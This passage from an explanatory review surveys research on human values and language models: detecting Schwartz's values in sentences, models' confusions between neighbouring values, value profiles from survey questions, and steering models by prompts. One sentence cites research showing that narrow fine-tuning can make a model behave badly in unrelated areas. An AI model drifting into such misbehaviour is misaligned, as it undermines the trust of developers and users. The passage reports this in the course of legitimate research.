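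Once a taxonomy has these lower levels, evaluating a community depends mostly on them. The program that scored the mutual-aid community used only the properties, their importances and the members' behaviour, so it would have given the same result if the top node had been called "loyalty". Abstract labels still help people discuss what they want, notice that two communities mean different things by the same word, and think of a new property when an old one fails. A well-tested list of values is a useful checklist for these purposes, since it can remind designers of values that nobody has mentioned.

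*Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* (2020) asks whether anyone should model human values formally, and proposes a two-part test. The model must bear a reasonable relation to the values it represents, and people must be able to use it for a purpose that supports those values. Everyone it affects should also be able to draw meaningful conclusions from it. A version of uHelp that counted only the times people were chosen to help might pass the first part, because being chosen is related to giving. It would fail the second if it refused help to a single mother who had offered to help every week but had never been chosen.

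## Finding values in text and in language models

A program that takes people's values into account needs data on what those values are. One source is text. People express many of their values in newspapers, party manifestos and messages to each other, and researchers have trained programs to identify values in such texts. Researchers have also begun to give value questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to steer these models towards chosen values.

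Recognising a value, favouring it and adopting it on request are different abilities, so success at one is not evidence of success at another. A historian can recognise a love of power in a dictator's speech without sharing it, and an actor can play the dictator without being able to analyse the speech. Similarly, a language model that correctly labels a sentence as expressing power may show no sign of favouring power in its own answers.

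### Nineteen labels for one sentence

In 2022, Johannes Kiesel and colleagues introduced the task of identifying the values behind arguments. Two public contests called ValueEval followed. The 2023 contest used short arguments, and the 2024 contest used single sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Yeste and Rosso's *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) uses the English version of the 2024 data, which contains 74,231 sentences. About 14% of these were originally in English, and the rest are machine translations from eight other languages.

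Annotators labeled each sentence with any of Schwartz's nineteen refined values it expressed. Under their guidelines, "We need to do more to protect the environment" expresses universalism–nature, and a sentence urging people to be content with what they have expresses humility. About half of the sentences express no value, and most values are rare. Societal security, one of the most common, appears in 8% to 9% of sentences, and humility appears in less than 3%.

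Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure for such rare labels, because a program that never assigned humility would be right about it more than 97% of the time. Researchers therefore use a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct labels that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program whose precision and recall are both one third has an F1 of 0.33. The contest averages the F1 scores of the nineteen values, so humility counts as much as societal security. The table shows the systems' scores.

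| System | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Best English entry in the 2024 contest | about 0.28 |
| DeBERTa with the usual cut-off | 0.282 |
| DeBERTa with an adjusted cut-off | 0.315 |
| Three versions of DeBERTa combined | 0.332 |
| Best single general-purpose language model | 0.238 |
| Two language-model systems combined | 0.277 |

DeBERTa is a fairly small language model that classifies text but does not write it. Yeste and Rosso trained it on 44,758 labelled sentences. It gives each value a probability and assigns those whose probability is above a cut-off, normally 0.5. Rare values seldom get that high, so the model misses most of them. Lowering the cut-off to about 0.3 raised the score by 0.033.

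Yeste and Rosso's other additions to the single model helped less. Giving the program the two previous sentences, or word lists that psychologists use to analyse language, raised the score by at most 0.005, too little to distinguish from chance. The score fell when one program removed sentences without values before another labelled the rest, because the first also removed sentences that expressed a value faintly.

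These scores are low, but much better than guessing. A program that assigned all nineteen values to every sentence would score only about 0.06. On the simpler task of deciding whether a sentence expressed any value, DeBERTa did only slightly better than a program that always answered "yes" would. Its F1 was about 0.73, which Yeste and Rosso describe as reliable, but always answering "yes" would score about 0.67 because half of the sentences express a value.

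The general-purpose models in this comparison were small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card, with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Yeste and Rosso left out the largest commercial models, so their results do not show that specialised programs are better than those models. The wording of the instructions also greatly affected scores. One model's score on the tuning data roughly doubled, from 0.087 to 0.177, when the instructions defined each value instead of asking the model to reason silently.

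### Does the circle help a program find values?

Most of these programs decide on each value separately, although Schwartz's theory describes how the values are related. A program could use the value circle to correct its labels. If it labeled a sentence as dominance with high confidence and as concern for equality with low confidence, the theory might be a reason to drop the second label, because the two values are opposed on the circle.

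Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, tested this idea. They spaced the nineteen values evenly round a circle and had the program choose the set of labels with the highest score:

score = evidence for each label + bonus for neighbouring labels − penalty for opposing labels

The evidence for a label is positive if its probability is above the cut-off. Suppose the evidence is 0.5 for dominance and 0.1 for concern, and the penalty for an opposing pair is 0.2. Both labels together score 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 for dominance alone, so the program drops concern. If the evidence for concern were 0.3, both together would score 0.6 and the program would keep them. The circle therefore only affects decisions about labels whose probability is slightly above the cut-off.

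Using the circle this way did not make the program noticeably more accurate. The average F1 rose from 0.2934 to 0.2943, and the program changed its labels for only about 357 of the 14,569 test sentences. Yeste and Rosso also tried using the circle during training, by penalising the program more for errors farther from the correct value. This gave an F1 of 0.2958, but a circle with the values in random order gave 0.2949, so the theory's ordering of the values contributed almost nothing.

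They did find that the program's labels became more consistent with the theory. Fewer of its errors were far from the correct value on Schwartz's circle, and neither a randomly ordered circle nor a map of which labels usually occur together had this effect. But they measured consistency by distance on Schwartz's circle, so a program that followed it had an advantage over one that followed a different one. The result shows that the method works as designed, but not that the circle helps a program find the values that human annotators saw.

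One likely reason for the small effect is that the bonus and penalty apply only to sentences with at least two labels, and annotators gave more than one value to 901 test sentences, about 6%. The circle also describes which values people tend to rank highly together, not which they mention together. A politician who promises to fight crime without restricting anyone's freedom refers to security and self-direction in one sentence because they conflict.

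### Which values do models confuse?

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave language models an easier task. They used 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten original values, and asked each model to rank the three values that best fitted each text. Twenty models gave usable answers. Their first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and the correct value was among their three choices 89.2% of the time.

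In 50.9% of the errors, the models chose a neighbour of the correct value on the circle. Some of this could happen by chance, because a model that overuses the label "benevolence" will often apply it to texts about universalism. To allow for this, Chetvergov and colleagues shuffled each model's wrong answers while keeping the number of times it used each label. After shuffling, the share of neighbouring values fell to 24.4%. Opposite values made up 6.4% of the real errors and 10.8% of the shuffled ones.

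Most of the common confusions went mainly in one direction:

| Correct value | Value the models named | How often | How often the reverse happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Errors in one direction don't cancel out when a researcher adds up many texts. If a newspaper used such a model to summarise letters about hospitals, the model would label many letters demanding equal treatment for everyone as letters about kindness, and the newspaper would underestimate its readers' concern for justice. The size of the problem depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the texts about universalism as "benevolence".

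Grouping the ten values into the four higher-order values removes some of these errors, because universalism and benevolence both belong to self-transcendence. The models as a group still understated conservation by three percentage points and overstated openness to change by about five.

The pattern of errors fits Schwartz's claim that neighbouring values are similar. It is not evidence that opposite values conflict, because a model would also confuse neighbours if their descriptions merely had similar meanings. Coelho and colleagues' study of word meanings raised the same doubt about people.

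People also find this task difficult. Two of twelve annotators labeled each text, and they chose the same value 62.4% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.58, where 1 is perfect. A single annotator's choice matched the official answer 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the best model, Gemma-4-26B.

Two other language models supplied the official answers, so this result does not show that the model recognises values better than people do. Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts on which those two models agreed, about a third of the texts both had labelled, and then selected the highest-scoring ones. A model could therefore do well by labelling texts the way other language models do. The two human annotators provide a partial check, since at least one of them confirmed the official answer for 95% of the texts. On the 611 texts where both confirmed it, the models'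 accuracy rose only slightly, to 70.6%. The selection also removed most of the ambiguous texts, so accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary writing.

### A ten-number profile for a language model

Researchers can also study which values a model's own answers favour. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 language models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey about religion, politics, work and family. They put every question to each model in 625 imaginary situations, or about 150,000 questions per model. The situations varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and the person's position in a hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues report a total of about 31.8 million questions, twice what these figures imply for 106 models, perhaps because they asked the questions both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

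To turn the answers into a profile, they used five language models to label each question with one of Schwartz's ten values, and took the majority vote. They converted the answers to numbers between 0 and 1. For a question about how important friends are, "very important" counts as 1, "rather important" as 0.66, "not very important" as 0.33 and "not at all important" as 0. If a model gives "very important" a probability of 60% and "rather important" 40%, its score for the question is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.66, or about 0.86. The scores for all the questions about a value determine the model's score for that value, and the ten value scores make up its profile.

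Zhang and colleagues calculated profiles for about 95,000 human respondents in the same way. The average distance between two people's profiles was 0.527. The main commercial models were on average much further from the average human profile, at 0.984, but they varied widely, with Doubao 1.5 at 0.536, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.608 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.505. Most of the commercial models scored highest on stimulation.

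This last result is doubtful because of how the questions were assigned to values. All five language models assigned the question about friends to stimulation and conformity, but in Schwartz's own questionnaire, "true friendship" is an item for benevolence. A model that rates friends as very important therefore scores higher on wanting excitement but not on caring about the people close to it. The same rules applied to the human respondents, so the distances between models and people may still be meaningful, but the ten scores are less reliable as measures of the values they are named after.

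The profiles are also weakened because many of the survey's questions are about specific attitudes and the scores are not centred. Zhang and colleagues sorted the human respondents into five types, one of which, with 24.4% of the respondents, had low scores on all ten values. They call this type "The Quiet Conformist", but some of its members may simply avoid the ends of a scale.

### How consistent are the answers?

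Zhang and colleagues argue that small changes make a language model's answers "swing", but that the answers also show "rigidity" because they keep returning to the same positions.

Their main evidence for the swing is a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered each question five times. The answers to mathematics questions were stable. When the models had to guess which emoji belonged to a message, more than half of the questions produced different answers. This shows that the models are inconsistent when the right answer is unclear, but it doesn't show that their values are inconsistent, since someone could be unsure which emoji fits a message and still have firm views on honesty.

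The 625 situations are a better test because they involve the survey questions themselves. The situation affected the scores for power, stimulation and hedonism most, and barely changed those for universalism and benevolence. Pressure from social norms and hierarchy had the largest effects. Step-by-step reasoning made the models about 12% less sensitive to the situation overall but more sensitive to descriptions of risk. It also raised the scores for hedonism and achievement slightly, by about 0.05.

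Zhang and colleagues also report that about half of the 21 models they examined most closely varied less than the population of any country in the survey. They conclude that models don't reflect human diversity and are poor substitutes for human respondents. The comparison is uneven because it sets one model's answers in many situations against many people's answers. One person who took the survey 625 times would probably vary less than a whole country too. A stronger reason for their conclusion is that different companies' models tend to have similar profiles, so even a mixture of models would leave out much of the human range.

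New versions of a model often had different value profiles from earlier ones, so any statement about "the values of GPT" or "the values of Claude" needs to name the version.

### Is a human questionnaire valid for a language model?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models have an intrinsic value system. This conclusion depends on their definition of a model's values as a stable structure of preferences that appears in its judgments across different contexts. A model can meet this definition without having feelings or wanting anything. Schwartz's definition also requires motivation and emotion, and a pattern of answers is not enough to show either.

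There is a good case against using these questionnaires on language models. When a woman says that a person who wants to be rich is "very much like me", psychologists assume that she has compared the description with her own wishes. Companies train a language model on human writing, including many people's statements about what matters to them, and then train it to answer in approved ways. It could generate the answer that friends are very important because people usually say so, or because its makers rewarded warm answers, even if it has no friends and no wish for them.

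A single sentence of instructions can also completely change a model's answers. People can play roles too, but an actor who plays a tyrant still makes decisions as himself when he isn't acting. It is unclear whether a model's ordinary answers similarly reflect values of its own or are only the role that its training made most likely.

Measurement invariance is a further problem because it is hard to establish even between two countries, and a person and a language model differ much more. Zhang and colleagues accept that these scales were designed for people and may miss features of models that have no human equivalent. They suggest developing new methods that examine a model's internal representations directly.

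The best counterargument is that psychologists cannot observe human motives directly either. They trust value questionnaires largely because the scores predict behavior, such as how people vote or whether they share money in a game. Researchers could come to trust a model's profile in the same way. If models with high scores for security also recommended safer investments and more cautious medical treatment, the score would be useful to anyone choosing a model, even if nobody knew whether the model had motives.

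This reply makes the dispute partly testable, but the test has to compare a model's answers with its actions. ValueActionLens, a project of this kind that Chetvergov and colleagues mention, examines the gap between the values that models state and the actions they choose. A demanding version would use models that carry out tasks on their own. Researchers could measure how highly a model rates protecting nature, then ask it to book a hundred business trips, with no mention of the environment in the request, and count how often it chose the train. A close match would justify treating the profile as a prediction of the model's behavior. Without one, the profile is best understood as a summary of how the model answers survey questions.

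### Steering a model towards a value

The easiest way to steer a model is to tell it what to value. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) tested whether telling a model to hold one value also changed its answers about the others, as the circle predicts. The questions to seven language models began with instructions such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", followed by Schwartz's description of that value.

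They first asked the models whether they agreed with statements about politics, ethics, religion and personality. The instructions changed the answers a great deal, and in the expected pattern. For example, the statements Qwen3-235B agreed with when told to value conservation tended to be ones it did not agree with when told to value openness to change, and self-enhancement and self-transcendence were opposed in a similar way. Models agreed more with conservative political statements when instructed to value conservation or self-enhancement. A company that told its assistant to value tradition, hoping to please older customers, might therefore also change the assistant's answers about politics.

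Yehudai and colleagues then had the models complete the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, 100 times for each instruction. They treated the results as the answers of a population and mapped the correlations between the ten values. All seven models produced a circle. The models' maps scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for similarity to the human map, where 1 is an exact match.

The circle appeared because the instruction to favour one value had different effects on the other nine. The instruction to value power, for example, affected achievement differently from universalism. If every instruction had raised one value and left the other nine alone, combining the ten groups would not have produced a circle, because all pairs of values would have had the same correlation, −1/9, and no value would have been closer to one than to another.

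The models may have learned this pattern from descriptions of the theory. Schwartz's articles and questionnaires have been public for decades, and the instructions used his definitions, which closely resemble the portraits in the questionnaire. Even a model trained on no psychology could have learned from novels and news reports that people who seek power often care about success. The result is therefore good evidence that models can reproduce the human pattern, but not independent support for Schwartz's explanation of it.

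The mix of instructions also affected how well the models matched people. According to research cited by Yehudai and colleagues, up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. The match was best when a model with no value instruction represented these people, averaging 0.83. It averaged 0.79 when the ten instructions had equal weight.

Yehudai and colleagues also compared how values relate to behaviour in models and in people. The models answered questionnaires about helping others, donating to charity, personality and everyday activities, and made choices in a game that involved giving money to charity. The correlations between the models' values and these answers and choices resembled those in human studies, with an average similarity of 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity fell to 0.42 when the model received a completed value questionnaire instead of a direct instruction,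 so the models were worse at predicting a person's behaviour from that person's answers.

Nearly all of this behaviour consisted of further answers to questionnaires. Answers about often visiting relatives did not describe real visits, and the money the models gave away in a game was imaginary. The results may help researchers try out a study before they pay human participants, but they do not show that a model instructed to value benevolence would treat a real customer more kindly.

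### Do the side effects follow the circle?

Zhang and colleagues also steered two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.2-3B, to raise power or tradition, or to lower stimulation or universalism, but the other values hardly changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a prompt raised the score for power from 0.44 to 0.85, and they report that the other nine scores stayed close to their original levels. If the side effects had followed the circle, universalism and benevolence should have fallen noticeably.

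The two findings may differ because the researchers prompted the models differently. Telling a model to imagine a person who loves power can lead it to infer that person's other views, while a prompt that sets a target for one score may change the relevant answers and little else. The measures differ too, since Zhang and colleagues inferred values from attitudes while Yehudai and colleagues used Schwartz's portraits. Giving the same models both kinds of prompt and the same questionnaire would test the first explanation.

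If steering changes a model's whole character, developers can use the circle to decide which other values to check for unintended changes, starting with those on the opposite side. If steering changes only the targeted answers, there is less to check, but the model may then combine values in ways that are rare among people, such as a strong wish to dominate others and an equally strong concern for equality.

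Prompts had little effect on tradition in the two models, and Zhang and colleagues recommend further training for values like this. They also tried to predict the least intensive method that would work for each of the ten values in each model: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, further training on examples, or a more thorough retraining. On new data, 14 of their 20 predictions were correct. But a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so a developer who always tried a prompt first would have done better than one who followed the predictions.

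Further training can have side effects unrelated to Schwartz's circle of values. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Jan Betley and others showing that training a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. A questionnaire with ten values is unlikely to reveal such a change, so a developer who retrains a model also has to test it on the tasks it will perform.

### Values that are not on Schwartz's list

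All these studies start from Schwartz's values, which he developed to describe people. An AI assistant doesn't eat, age or compete for jobs, so it may need a different list. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, started instead from real conversations with users and identified 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in them.

Many of these values concern doing a task well or handling information properly. Transparency, for example, appeared in many kinds of conversation, while historical accuracy appeared mainly when people asked about controversial events. Schwartz's list covers such values only indirectly. A historian may care about accuracy because she wants to be honest (benevolence), because she wants others to admire her work (achievement) or because she enjoys finding things out for herself (self-direction). The accuracy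 of an assistant's answer usually matters more to the user than which of these motives the answer resembles.

A list of 3,307 values is too long for most comparisons, and many entries are closer to norms for a particular task than to values in Schwartz's sense. "Historical accuracy", for example, applies to questions about wars and elections but not to a request for a bedtime story. The list is more useful for describing what an assistant does than for explaining why it does it.

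Another option is to add missing values to Schwartz's list. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), a review by Hua Shen and colleagues of research on how people and AI systems adapt to each other, adds a category for the values people want AI tools to have. These can differ from what people want from life. Someone who values excitement above everything else may still want predictable tax software, so giving the software its owner's value profile would be a mistake.
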